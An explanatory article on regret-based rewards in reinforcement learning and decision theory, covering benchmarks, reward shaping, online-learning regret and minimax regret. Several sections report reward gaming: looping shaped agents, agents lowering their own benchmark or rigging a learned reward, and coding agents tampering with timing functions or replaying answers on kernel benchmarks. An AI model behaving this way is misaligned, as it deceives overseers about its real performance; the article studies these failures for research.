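# Regret-based rewards: scoring an agent against the best achievable outcome

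## What does it mean to score an agent against the best achievable outcome?

A regret-based reward scores an agent by how far its result fell short of the best result its task allowed. The idea comes from decision theory. Researchers have adopted it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. One use is deciding which tasks an agent should train on.

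An agent might collect 8 points in a task where 10 were possible, and 2 points in another task where 2 was the maximum. The first performance earned more points, but it ranks lower when scored by shortfall, because the agent fell 2 points short of the best achievable outcome in the first task and matched it in the second.

### Tasks, policies and returns

A *task* is one fully specified environment. Its layout, rules of movement and rewards are fixed, although chance may still affect what happens. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the situation, and then acts. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed so far. The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects in a task. Later rewards are usually discounted by multiplying the reward at time step t by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Because the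 return can vary by chance, comparisons normally use the expected return, written V(π, θ) for policy π in task θ.

The *benchmark* is the best achievable return in the task, and *regret* is the benchmark minus the agent's own expected return there. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, use the standard form:

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

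Suppose a maze gives 1 point at the goal, with γ = 0.99. The shortest route reaches the goal at step 10, for a return of about 0.904. An agent that wanders and arrives at step 20 gets about 0.818, so its regret is about 0.086. If a wall seals off the goal, the benchmark and every policy's return are 0, so regret is also 0. Regret can't be negative when the benchmark is a true maximum. To use regret as a reward, a designer gives the agent *minus* its regret, so that zero is the top score.

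Regret becomes more useful when an agent must cope with many tasks. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced a convenient way to describe such a collection, in which the developer writes an environment but leaves some of its parameters open. In the paper's navigation example, the agent must always reach a goal, and the open parameters are the positions of the goal and obstacles. Each setting of the parameters is a task, usually called a level in this literature. Dennis and colleagues also let the parameters change during an episode. For example, a simulated robot might be pushed differently at each time step. In the mazes of Beukman and colleagues, each setting fixes only the positions of the goal and obstacles, while the way the agent moves and the reward function are the same in every level.

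*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still uses this definition, and so does *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where an agent has "mastered" an environment once it has no regret left there. In both, the agent has one policy for the whole collection of tasks, while the benchmark policy may differ from task to task.

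### Best achievable by whom?

The formula takes the maximum over a set of policies, and adding policies to that set can only raise the benchmark or leave it unchanged. An invented example shows how much the choice of set can affect the agent's regret.

One of four closed boxes holds a prize worth 12 points, and a robot may open one box. Before opening it, the robot may scan any group of boxes to find out whether the prize is among them, but it loses 1 point per scan. The position of the prize is the open parameter, so there are four tasks, which are equally likely and look identical to the robot at the start. The robot's processor is slow, so it has time to process only one scan per round. The robot hasn't learned anything yet, so it opens a box at random, for an expected return of 3.

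| Benchmark | How it gets its return | Return | Regret of the random robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy that knows where the prize is | Opens the right box at once | 12 | 9 |
| The best policy with the robot's own information | Scans two boxes, then one box of the pair that holds the prize, then opens the right one | 12 − 2 = 10 | 7 |
| The best policy within the robot's capabilities | Scans two boxes, then guesses between the two that remain | ½ × 12 − 1 = 5 | 2 |
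| Another robot's observed result | Scans once and guesses right | 12 − 1 = 11 | 8 |

The same behaviour falls 9 points short of the best or only 2, depending on whose best it is compared with. The other robot's result also depends on luck. If it had guessed wrong, it would have finished with −1, and the random robot's regret would have been −4.

The usual formula gives the 12. It takes the maximum separately for each task, and for the task with the prize in box 3, one of the available policies is "open box 3 without scanning". That policy has no more information than the robot has, and the slow processor could easily run it. It happens to suit this task. A designer who wants 10 or 5 instead has to require a single policy for all four tasks and average its returns over them. Under the task-by-task benchmark, the robot will always have some regret, called irreducible regret, that no single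 policy can remove.

Control engineers give the benchmark more information than is usual in reinforcement learning, where the benchmark policy fits the settings of the task but meets chance events only as they occur. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines regret as the cost a controller incurs minus the cost of a clairvoyant controller, which is given the entire sequence of disturbances before it acts. For an aircraft, that would mean every gust of the coming flight. When a controller has only partial measurements of the system, it is much less clear which clairvoyant controller to compare it with, according to *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control* (2020). That paper chooses one using a standard criterion known as H2, and names a more pessimistic criterion, H-infinity, as another natural choice.

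At the other extreme, the agent has complete information about its task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the policy receives the task's parameters as input along with the current state, so a benchmark that uses those parameters has no information the agent lacks.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define both of the middle benchmarks for an agent that does have to guess. A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility, averaged over the environments it might be in, given what it has perceived so far. It doesn't need to be omniscient, and it earns 10 in the box case. But this definition assumes that the agent can think instantly, which no real machine can do. Their example is chess under tournament rules on an ordinary computer. A program that searches every line to the end of the game would choose the right move,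 but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on the clock. They therefore propose *bounded optimality*, which uses as its benchmark the best program that the agent's own machine can run, counting the effect of computation delays on the result. A machine with eight megabytes of memory has a finite number of possible programs, so at least one of them has the best expected tournament score, although nobody knows which.

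So a benchmark of this kind usually has to be estimated. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models in a block-stacking game. In one task, a model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could, and it could measure each block as often as it liked with a noisy ruler. The researchers separately asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers, each built from the two blocks that would look tallest given errors of that size. The average height of these towers is an estimate of what the model could have reached if it had fully used its ability to measure.

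The final score places actual performance on a scale from random play (0) to this capability benchmark (1). On that scale, a slow robot that scans once and guesses would score 1, though it falls 7 points short of the clairvoyant 12. Similarly, in the experiment, no model perfectly completed a harder task that required planning and building two towers, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high. Most models fell short of their own benchmark somewhere, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job. The method assumes that a model holds back less on a small subtask than on a long task. If it also holds back on the subtask, the benchmark will be too low.

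The remaining option is to compare the agent with another agent on the same task. Beukman and colleagues point out that the optimal policy for each task is generally unavailable, so most methods approximate regret. Dennis and colleagues do this by training a second agent and subtracting the first agent's return from the second agent's return in the same environment. This method doesn't require knowing the best achievable return, but its accuracy depends on how good the second agent is. If both agents fail at a task that a better agent could solve, the measured regret is zero.

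### Regret over many rounds, and regret as a feeling

Regret means something different in online learning, where a learner picks one of k actions in each of n rounds. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines *cumulative regret* as the total payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight minus the learner's total payoff. Dividing by n gives the regret per round. In this classical model an action affects only the payoff of its own round, whereas a wrong turn in a maze also affects later steps.

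Cumulative regret against a fixed comparator can be zero even when the learner could have earned more. Suppose two levers take turns paying out 1 point, and a learner pulls the left one for ten rounds. It earns 5 points, the same as always pulling the right one, so its cumulative regret is 0. Choosing the best lever in each round would have earned 10. *Dynamic regret* accounts for this difference by letting the comparator change from round to round, and *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) notes that it can never be smaller than the fixed-comparator version. Regret per task, added up over a series of tasks, is closer to dynamic regret because it uses a new best for every task. A learner that switched levers correctly every time would have a fixed-comparator regret of −5, but per-task regret cannot be negative when each task is scored against its own true maximum.

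Learning is called "no-regret" if the agent's average shortfall per round against any fixed choice shrinks to zero or below as the rounds go on. The agent need not do its best in every task. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) gives the example of a player who must guess a number between 0 and 1 in every round and pays the squared error. If the player always guesses the average of the numbers so far, total regret after T rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln T, even if an adversary chooses the numbers. After 1,000 rounds, total regret is less than 32, or about 0.03 per round.

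Cumulative regret also counts the mistakes a learner makes while it is still learning. *Simple regret* scores only the final choice, and reducing one can conflict with reducing the other. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) studies repeated choice among options of unknown value. In that setting, simple regret falls fastest only if the learner tries every option a number of times proportional to the number of rounds. To keep cumulative regret low, it can try inferior options only about as many times as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The per-task regret of a finished policy resembles simple regret in that it does not count mistakes made during training.

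All these measures come from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed comparing an action's utility with that of the best action in the same state of the world. If each task is treated as a state of the world, this comparison gives the regret per task. Savage called the quantity "loss". According to Orabona, the name "regret" seems to come from John Milnor, and Savage disliked it because it was "charged with emotion" and could suggest that the person always finds out what he missed.

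Regret as an emotion depends on what a person finds out. In *Regret in Games*, Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026) model it as the gap between what a person gets and what he *believes* he would have got had he chosen differently. In their example, Bob must accept or reject a job offer before he knows whether a better one exists elsewhere. In one version he finds out after he takes the job, and in the other he never does. If Bob cares enough about avoiding regret, the model predicts that he rejects the offer in the first version and accepts it in the second. Regret in the technical sense is the same in both versions because the available jobs and salaries are the same. An agent with a regret-based reward need not feel anything or know what the benchmark was.

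### Why a designer might want such a score

Raw return depends on both the agent's skill and how easy the task is. For example, if the numbers in Orabona's guessing game come at random from a fixed distribution, a player who knows the distribution does best to guess its mean, and their average penalty per round is then the variance. That is about 0.083 for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and about 0.003 for numbers spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. A player who averages 0.09 per round on the wide spread is therefore close to perfect, while one who averages 0.05 on the narrow spread is doing badly, despite the lower penalty. Subtracting the best possible player's penalty removes the part that no amount of skill could have avoided.

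*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) uses the same idea to define an agent's capability. It measures how close the agent's play comes to its best response to the other players, whatever its own objectives are, so an agent in a poor position can be as capable as one in a good position. This measure is a fraction of the attainable utility, whereas regret is the difference between the attainable utility and the utility achieved. A designer who must choose one policy for many tasks can also use minimax regret, which selects the policy whose largest regret on any task is smallest.

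The value of a solution sometimes depends on what the agent was able to do. Two agents might build equally mediocre towers, one because it could only measure poorly and the other because it didn't bother to measure well. The first may have built the best tower it could, while the second held back. The towers are equally good if only height matters, but to find out whether each agent used its abilities, we need to compare its tower with the best one that agent could have built. Comparing both towers with the tallest possible one would make the agents look equally bad.

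Return still matters. The agent with no regret at the start of this section earned 2 points, and a user who needed 8 would have been better served by the performance that fell short of the best achievable outcome.

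## When does subtracting the best achievable score change what an agent is rewarded for?

Often it changes nothing. Suppose an agent faces tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and its designer wants the policy with the best average score. Averaging the regret formula over the tasks gives:

average regret of π = average of the benchmarks − average return of π

The average benchmark is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by lowest average regret gives the same order as ranking them by highest average return. In the box example above, the benchmark is 12 wherever the prize is, so returns of 3, 5 and 10 become regrets of 9, 7 and 2.

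*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves an identity that shows what the constant consists of. For policies that can't tell which task they are in:

average regret = (highest average return of any one policy − the agent's average return) + lowest average regret of any one policy

For the robot that opens a box at random, regret is (10 − 3) + 2 = 9. Better behaviour could recover the 7 but not the 2, which is irreducible regret. If policies can observe the task's parameters, one policy can follow the best behaviour for every task, so the last term is zero.

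The cancellation depends on averaging. Judging policies only by their largest regret can favor a different policy, because the benchmark differs from task to task. The cancellation can also fail if the agent's actions affect which task it gets or what its benchmark is.

### Regret one step at a time

Regret for a whole task comes as one number at the end. An agent that fell 4 points short in a maze still doesn't know which turns cost it the points. A designer who knows the best achievable return from every position can spread the regret over the steps. Write V\*(s) for the best expected return from state s onwards. After an action that earns reward r and leads from s to s′, the agent receives:

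r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)

The first two terms together give the best total still achievable after the agent acts, and the last term is the best total achievable before it acts. The difference is how much the action lowered the best achievable total.

In a maze without discounting, where each step gives a reward of −1 and the exit is 10 steps away, V\* at the start is −10. A step's score is its reward plus V\* at the new position minus V\* at the old one. A first step towards the exit scores −1 − 9 + 10 = 0, and a first step away from it scores −1 − 11 + 10 = −2. An agent that takes two wrong steps needs 14 steps in all, so its return is −14 and its regret is 4, the sum of the two penalties. The step scores always add up to the return minus the benchmark, because the V\* of each position along the way is added once and subtracted once, leaving only V\* at the start.

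When outcomes are partly random, the step scores are right only on average. Suppose an agent can take 4 points for certain or toss a coin for 10 points or nothing. Tossing is better, with an average of 5, so V\* is 5. But if the agent tosses and loses, it scores −5 for the better choice, while taking the 4 points would have scored −1. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) removes this luck by using the expected value of the step score, which is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. V\*(s) is the Q\* of the best action, so a best action scores zero and any other scores below zero. Tossing the coin now scores 0 however it lands, and taking the 4 points scores −1.

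Regret and return can still rank fragments of behaviour differently. Knox and colleagues compare two fragments of two steps each, in a task where the agent loses 1 point per step. Both have a return of −2, but one has a regret of 4 because it leads away from the goal, while the other has a regret of 0. Regret and return rank complete attempts the same way if the attempts begin in the same place and no randomness is involved.

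### Why the best policy survives, even with a wrong benchmark

Giving an agent extra rewards along the way, known as *reward shaping*, can teach it the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) works out when it is safe. In lecture slides on that paper, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so a cyclist who goes back and forth gains a point every two steps and does better by never reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50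 metres.

To fix this, the designer picks any function Φ(s), known as a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. If Φ rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward adds 3 points and a step back takes 3 away. These cancel, so going back and forth once again loses the agent 2 points. Per-step regret is the special case in which Φ is V\*.

Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The proof starts from the Bellman equation, in which Q\*(s, a) equals the expected value of r + γ max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′). Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation for the shaped rewards, with Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q\*(s, a). Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the same. The value of every other policy also drops by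 Φ(s), so a policy that was 1 point worse than the best is still 1 point worse.

The proof holds even if Φ is wrong. Suppose the designer's estimate of V\* is 4 points too high for one square of a maze. The agent gets 4 points too many when it enters the square and loses them when it leaves. The individual step scores are no longer true regrets, but the total over the attempt changes only by an amount that depends on the starting position. However, the estimate must be the same, normally zero, wherever a task can end, because otherwise the agent keeps the surplus at some exits and not at others.

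Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't get them but starts with Φ as its guess of the values. A wrong estimate is therefore like a wrong first guess, which may slow learning but doesn't change what the learner should end up doing.

Ng and colleagues also showed that every other transformation of the rewards, apart from rescaling by a positive factor, can lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies. Errors that depend on the action as well as the state can change which policy is optimal. Knox and colleagues found that the exact Q\* − V\* works as a reward, but a learned version may give the best action in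 some state a score above zero. If the scores around a loop then add up to more than zero, the agent can collect them on every lap, like the cyclist.

### The two doors

Per-step regret charges the agent for moving to a worse position. If the score leaves that charge out, the agent's incentives change.

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. Door L leads to a task worth at most 10 points, on which this agent would score 8. Door R leads to a task worth at most 2 points, on which it would score 2. The designer can set the benchmark before the agent chooses, when 10 points are still achievable, or recompute it for the task behind the chosen door.

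| Choice | Return | Score with the benchmark fixed before the choice | Score with the benchmark recomputed after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This agent takes L | 8 | 8 − 10 = −2 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| This agent takes R | 2 | 2 − 10 = −8 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| A perfect agent takes L | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| A perfect agent takes R | 2 | 2 − 10 = −8 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

With the fixed benchmark, the agent does better by taking L, as it would if it were scored on return. With the recomputed benchmark, it does better by taking R, which earns a perfect score but 6 points less return. In the per-step version, the agent scores 2 − 10 = −8 for walking through door R. The recomputed benchmark leaves out this loss because it is calculated after the agent has gone through the door.

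More skill does not solve the problem. A perfect agent scores 0 behind either door, so it has no reason to prefer L or to object if someone offers to brick it up. An almost perfect agent, which would get 9.9 points behind L, has a reason to accept the offer, because it would give up 7.9 points of return for a score that is 0.1 higher.

Subtracting the best achievable score doesn't change what an agent is rewarded for if someone else assigns the task, because the agent can't affect that score. It can matter when the agent chooses its own tasks. For example, an agent might divide a long project into stages and receive a regret score for each one. It could do well by making early decisions that leave only easy work for later.

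### Should lost options still count?

Decision theorists have faced the same question in problems with several stages. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) ask whether the benchmark should include *forgone opportunities*, plans available at the start that the decision maker's own actions have since ruled out.

Their example is a student with an exam in two days who doesn't know whether it will be hard. She wants to keep her largest possible regret small. The following payoffs fit their conditions:

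| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret, all three plans | Largest regret, only the plans left on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 7 | no longer possible |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Play both days | 2 | 7 | 8 | 2 |

On the first day, playing and then studying has the smallest maximum regret, so the student plays. On the second day, she can no longer study for two days. If she drops that plan from the comparison, the best result for a hard exam falls from 10 to 4, and playing again looks better than studying. She then plays on both days, which is the plan she ranked last on the first day. If she keeps the two-day study plan in the comparison, she studies on the second day as she intended.

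Halpern and Leung prove that a decision maker who compares against a fixed set of plans and gets no new information never reverses an earlier preference. If she learns something new, the fixed set is still necessary to rule out reversals but no longer sufficient.

When an agent minimises its largest regret, options it no longer has still affect its later choices. A consequentialist could fairly object that it is irrational to care about such options. Leaving them out can also make the problem easier, because the decision maker has fewer plans to rank. The objection does not apply to an agent that maximises its average score. Once an option is gone, the old benchmark is a constant and drops out of every later comparison, so it affects only the earlier decision, when the agent could still have kept the option.

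A program can't minimize regret by solving the last stages of a game first and working backwards, as it could for ordinary costs, unless it carries information about the earlier options forward. Filiot, Le Gall and Raskin (2018) show why with a game in *Iterated Regret Minimization in Game Graphs*. To minimize regret over the whole game, the player should take a guaranteed cost of 3 at a midway point. But considered from that point alone, a gamble that costs either 0 or 4 has the smaller maximum regret, 1 instead of 3.

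### When an agent can lower its own benchmark

In general, an agent's expected score is its expected return minus the expected benchmark under its policy. An action therefore raises the agent's score if it lowers the benchmark by more than it lowers the agent's return.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, found this problem in the standard definition of cumulative regret, which compares a learner with the best fixed action over many rounds. The comparison uses the payoffs of each round as they were, but if the environment reacts to the learner, those payoffs partly depend on what the learner did earlier. In their proof, one first action leads to a loss of 1 point in every later round, whatever the learner does next. A learner that makes this mistake still has zero standard regret, because every alternative action would have lost the same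 points in those rounds. An algorithm could exploit this by repeating an action that makes the next round equally bad for every option, which Arora and colleagues call learning to make its competitors look bad.

A benchmark built from the agent's own past results has a similar weakness. Suppose an agent can earn up to 10 points in each of ten rounds, and its score for a round is its result minus the previous round's result, starting from zero. If it earns 10 every time, it scores 10 in the first round and 0 in the others. If it earns nothing for nine rounds and 10 in the last, its total score is also 10, although it has collected 10 points instead of 100. If the designer rewards improvements but doesn't punish declines, the agent can raise its total score to 50 by alternating between 10 and 0.

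Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes the use of current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. An enterprise that does better this year earns more now but faces a harder target next year, so it has to weigh the two.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which people responded to this incentive. Firms could respond to high output by raising requirements or cutting pay, and there were substantial ratchet effects, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) uses a model to show that the tests in earlier studies can indicate a ratchet effect where there is none.

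An artificial agent has this incentive only if its objective covers later rounds. If it is trained to maximize only the current round's reward, it gains nothing by holding back, even though its result will become the benchmark for the next round. The incentive grows with the weight the agent gives to future rounds.

When the benchmark is someone else's result, the agent can gain by making the other do worse. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, studies workers whose pay depends on how they compare with colleagues. He finds that smaller pay differences reduce uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm, although better workers may resent them. An agent rewarded with its own return minus another agent's has a similar incentive to these workers, because lowering the other's return by one point raises its reward as much as earning one more point itself. Running the two agents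 in separate copies of the task prevents direct interference, but agents that train together may still collude, which is a concern in PAIRED.

### Rigging the standard itself

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study a more general problem, in which an agent learns its reward function while already trying to maximise it. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. Even if asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions, the child asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than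 1.

They also trained agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Agents lost 0.1 points for each move. In one version, both parents would have answered "doctor" if asked which career was right. An agent that had asked neither parent considered the two careers equally likely to be right, so it valued the money at 5 points, half of the full 10. It learned to take the money without asking, for which it expected 4.9 points after the move. Under the reward function that either parent would have confirmed, this earned −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. An agent scored by regret could similarly have a reason to avoid finding out how much was achievable, if doing so would raise its benchmark.

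Two conditions rule out this behaviour to different degrees. A learning process is *unriggable* if no policy can shift the expected reward function, and *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. An unriggable process can still allow some of the behaviour. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions but not the sides, so that it gets a point if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

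A benchmark is easier to protect when the designer only subtracts it. It can vary with luck, or even with what the agent does, as long as its average is the same under every policy, because the expected score is the expected return minus the expected benchmark. The chess trick doesn't work here because it changes which outcomes earn points, and subtracting a benchmark only moves the total up or down.

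### Coding agents and their reference programs

Some tasks for language model agents are now scored against a reference program. KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, scores an agent's program by its speed relative to a standard implementation. This score is a ratio, and the reference isn't the best achievable program, but the incentive is the same because an agent can raise its score by making its program faster or the reference slower.

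Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, used KernelBench to test agents that refine their own work over many attempts. Their best system wrote correct programs that beat the reference on 47 of 50 problems at the hardest level they used. They checked the code for prohibited patterns, guarded against programs that reuse the reference's outputs, and rejected any program that broke these rules. Their other test, MLE-Bench, scores agents on machine-learning competitions, where 0 is the result of a do-nothing submission and 100 is the threshold for a gold medal on the competition's leaderboard. MLE-Bench has no reference program that an agent could slow down, and the agent's code can't move the gold-medal threshold.

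*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) measures programs against the hardware's physical speed limit. Agents can't lower that limit, but the benchmark's checks still rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, as exploits. The most common exploit, at 6.4% of all submissions, was calculating at a lower precision than the task required. Another 3.3% tampered with the functions that measured running time, and others hid work from the timer or replayed stored answers. These exploits made the agents' own results look better than they were, and scoring against a limit that agents can't influence doesn't prevent that.

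A second measurement can help with both problems. *SpecBench* (2026) includes 43 tasks of this type and tests each program twice, once on a public test that the agent is trying to do better on and once on a private test that uses the program in more complex ways. It counts a case as reward hacking if the program beats the reference in the public test but not in the private one. If an agent only slowed the public reference, its advantage should disappear in the private test, provided that it couldn't interfere there too.

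### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to fix the benchmark before the agent's first choice, counting every outcome achievable at that point. This restores the preference for door L. The designer then has to know or estimate the best return for the whole problem, which may be much harder than for the task behind one door. Fixed benchmarks also go out of date. A firm that installs new machinery doesn't know at first how much its workers can produce, and could set better targets by learning from their results. But workers who expect this have a reason to produce less, so the firm has to choose between updating its targets and keeping the incentive to produce.

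Per-step regret allows the benchmark to change as long as the agent is penalized for any loss it causes. This requires an estimate of V\* for every state, although errors that depend only on the state don't change which policy is optimal. A shortcut that resets the benchmark at the start of each stage, without penalizing the agent for any loss in getting there, brings back the two-door problem.

Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret*, which compares the learner's result with what it would have got by following the alternative from the beginning, taking into account how the environment would have reacted. Under this definition, the learner with the disastrous first action has a large regret, as it should. The benchmark in the older definition "is a function of the player's actions", as *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) puts it, and policy regret removes that dependence.

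Policy regret is harder to keep low than ordinary regret. Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee that policy regret per round shrinks to zero if the environment's response can depend on all the learner's past actions. If the response depends only on a limited number of recent actions, the learner can repeat each action for a batch of rounds, so that the effects of earlier actions wear off, and learn from the average result. An algorithm whose ordinary regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds then has a policy regret that grows like the number of rounds to the power of 2/3. After a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies policy regret to opponents who adapt to the learner's most recent policies.

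Armstrong and colleagues use a counterfactual in a similar way. They imagine an agent whose reward function is written on a note in an envelope. If the agent has to maximise whatever the note says in an hour's time, it can write the note itself. If it has to maximise what the note *would* have said if the agent had never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing one. In their grid, they gave a second agent the reward function that it would have learned by walking straight to the mother. When the mother was certain to say "banker", this agent went directly to the money and earned 9.9 points, while the ordinary agent first walked over to ask and earned 9.5. A regret benchmark could likewise use the best return that would have been achievable if the agent had followed some default policy up to that point.

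Someone has to work out such a counterfactual, and the agent never observes it directly. The designer also has to define a great deal in advance, down to what counts as asking a parent. The remedy also makes it harder to correct an agent's objective while it is running, which designers often want to do. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. So a designer who wants to be able to raise the benchmark after spotting a mistake has to accept that the agent may gain by hiding the mistake.

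## How does minimising the largest regret differ from maximising average or worst-case score?

A designer who doesn't know which tasks an agent will face needs a rule for choosing between policies that do well on different tasks. Laplace's *principle of insufficient reason* treats all the tasks as equally likely, so it selects the policy with the highest average return. *Maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in a 1950 book, selects the policy with the highest worst-case return. *Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed in 1951, selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

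Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, gives Wald part of the credit for minimising the largest regret. Wald's own rule maximised the worst-case return, but he thought that in a typical problem the best achievable return is zero in every state of the world. Regret is then minus the return, so the two rules agree. Savage thought that regret was Wald's idea until Wald told him otherwise. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951; final version 1954) compared rules of this kind by the axioms they satisfy.

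Dennis and colleagues match each of the three rules to a way of training an agent. Domain randomisation corresponds to the principle of insufficient reason, and training on tasks that an adversary builds to lower the agent's return corresponds to maximin. Their own method, PAIRED, approximates minimax regret.

### Three policies, three winners

Suppose a designer has to choose one of three policies for three tasks:

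| Policy | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 5 | **8.3** | 0 | 8 |
| B | 15 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | **5** |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** | 18 |

The best returns for the three tasks are 20, 8 and 5. Policy A matches the best on tasks 1 and 3 but falls 8 points short on task 2. B falls 5 points short on task 1 and 4 on task 3, while C falls 18 short on task 1. Maximising the average therefore selects A, maximin selects C and minimax regret selects B. Choosing C over B raises the lowest return by 1 point but reduces the return on task 1 by 13.

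The average depends on how the designer counts the tasks. If task 2 comes in two versions that differ only in wall colour, and the designer lists them separately, A's average drops to 6.25 while B's stays at 8, so B now wins. One of Milnor's axioms rules this out by requiring that adding a copy of an existing task leave preferences unchanged. Puppe and Schlag (2007) call this axiom *column duplication* in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. Maximin and minimax regret both satisfy it, because a copy can't create a new lowest return or a new largest regret.

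Both rules achieve this by ignoring how likely each task is, which is a serious drawback when the designer has some idea of the probabilities. Writing in the 1950s, Savage imagined an even-money bet on whether internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it have the same largest regret, so minimax regret favours neither, and if the person may randomise, the minimax choice is to toss a coin. Yet Savage expected his readers to consider betting against obsolescence a very sound investment.

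Minimax regret can also sacrifice a lot in most cases to gain a little in the worst one. Suppose a statistician estimates a coin's chance of landing heads from 100 tosses, and the penalty is the squared error. The usual estimate is the proportion of heads, and its expected regret is largest for a fair coin, at 0.0025. The minimax-regret estimate adds five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails to the count, which gives an expected regret of about 0.0021 for every coin. But the usual estimate has a lower expected regret whenever the true chance is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, for example, its expected regret is only 0.0009. Savage discusses a version with a much larger sample, where the reduction in the largest regret is under 1%, and he thinks good judgement would ordinarily favour the usual estimate.

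The table excludes *mixed choices*, in which the designer picks a policy at random with chosen probabilities. Wald and Savage both allowed them. Using A with probability 5/13 and B with probability 8/13 would reduce the largest expected regret from 5 to about 3.1. Mixing would also rule out C under maximin, because using A with probability 7/12 and B with probability 5/12 gives an expected return of at least 3.3 on every task. Mixing can't raise the highest average, since a mixture's average lies between those of the policies in it.

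### Hopeless tasks

If we add a fourth task in which a wall seals off the goal, every policy scores 0 on it. All three policies then have a lowest return of 0, so they tie under maximin. Their regret on the new task is also 0, so minimax regret still selects B.

The problem is worse if the policies fail by slightly different amounts. Suppose A loses 10 points on the fourth task, C loses 10.1 and B loses 10.2. Maximin then selects A, regardless of the results on the other three tasks, because A did a tenth of a point better on a task that no policy could solve. The regrets on that task are only 0 for A, 0.1 for C and 0.2 for B, which are too small to stop minimax regret from selecting B.

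A task can have this effect without being hopeless, as long as it is poorer than the others. Puppe and Schlag give the example of a firm that faces either a recession or a boom, where any result in the recession is worse than any result in the boom. In their payoff example, which fits this case, one option earns 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, and the other earns 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second option, giving up 10 points in the boom to gain 1 point in the recession. Minimax regret selects the first, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 10 for the second.

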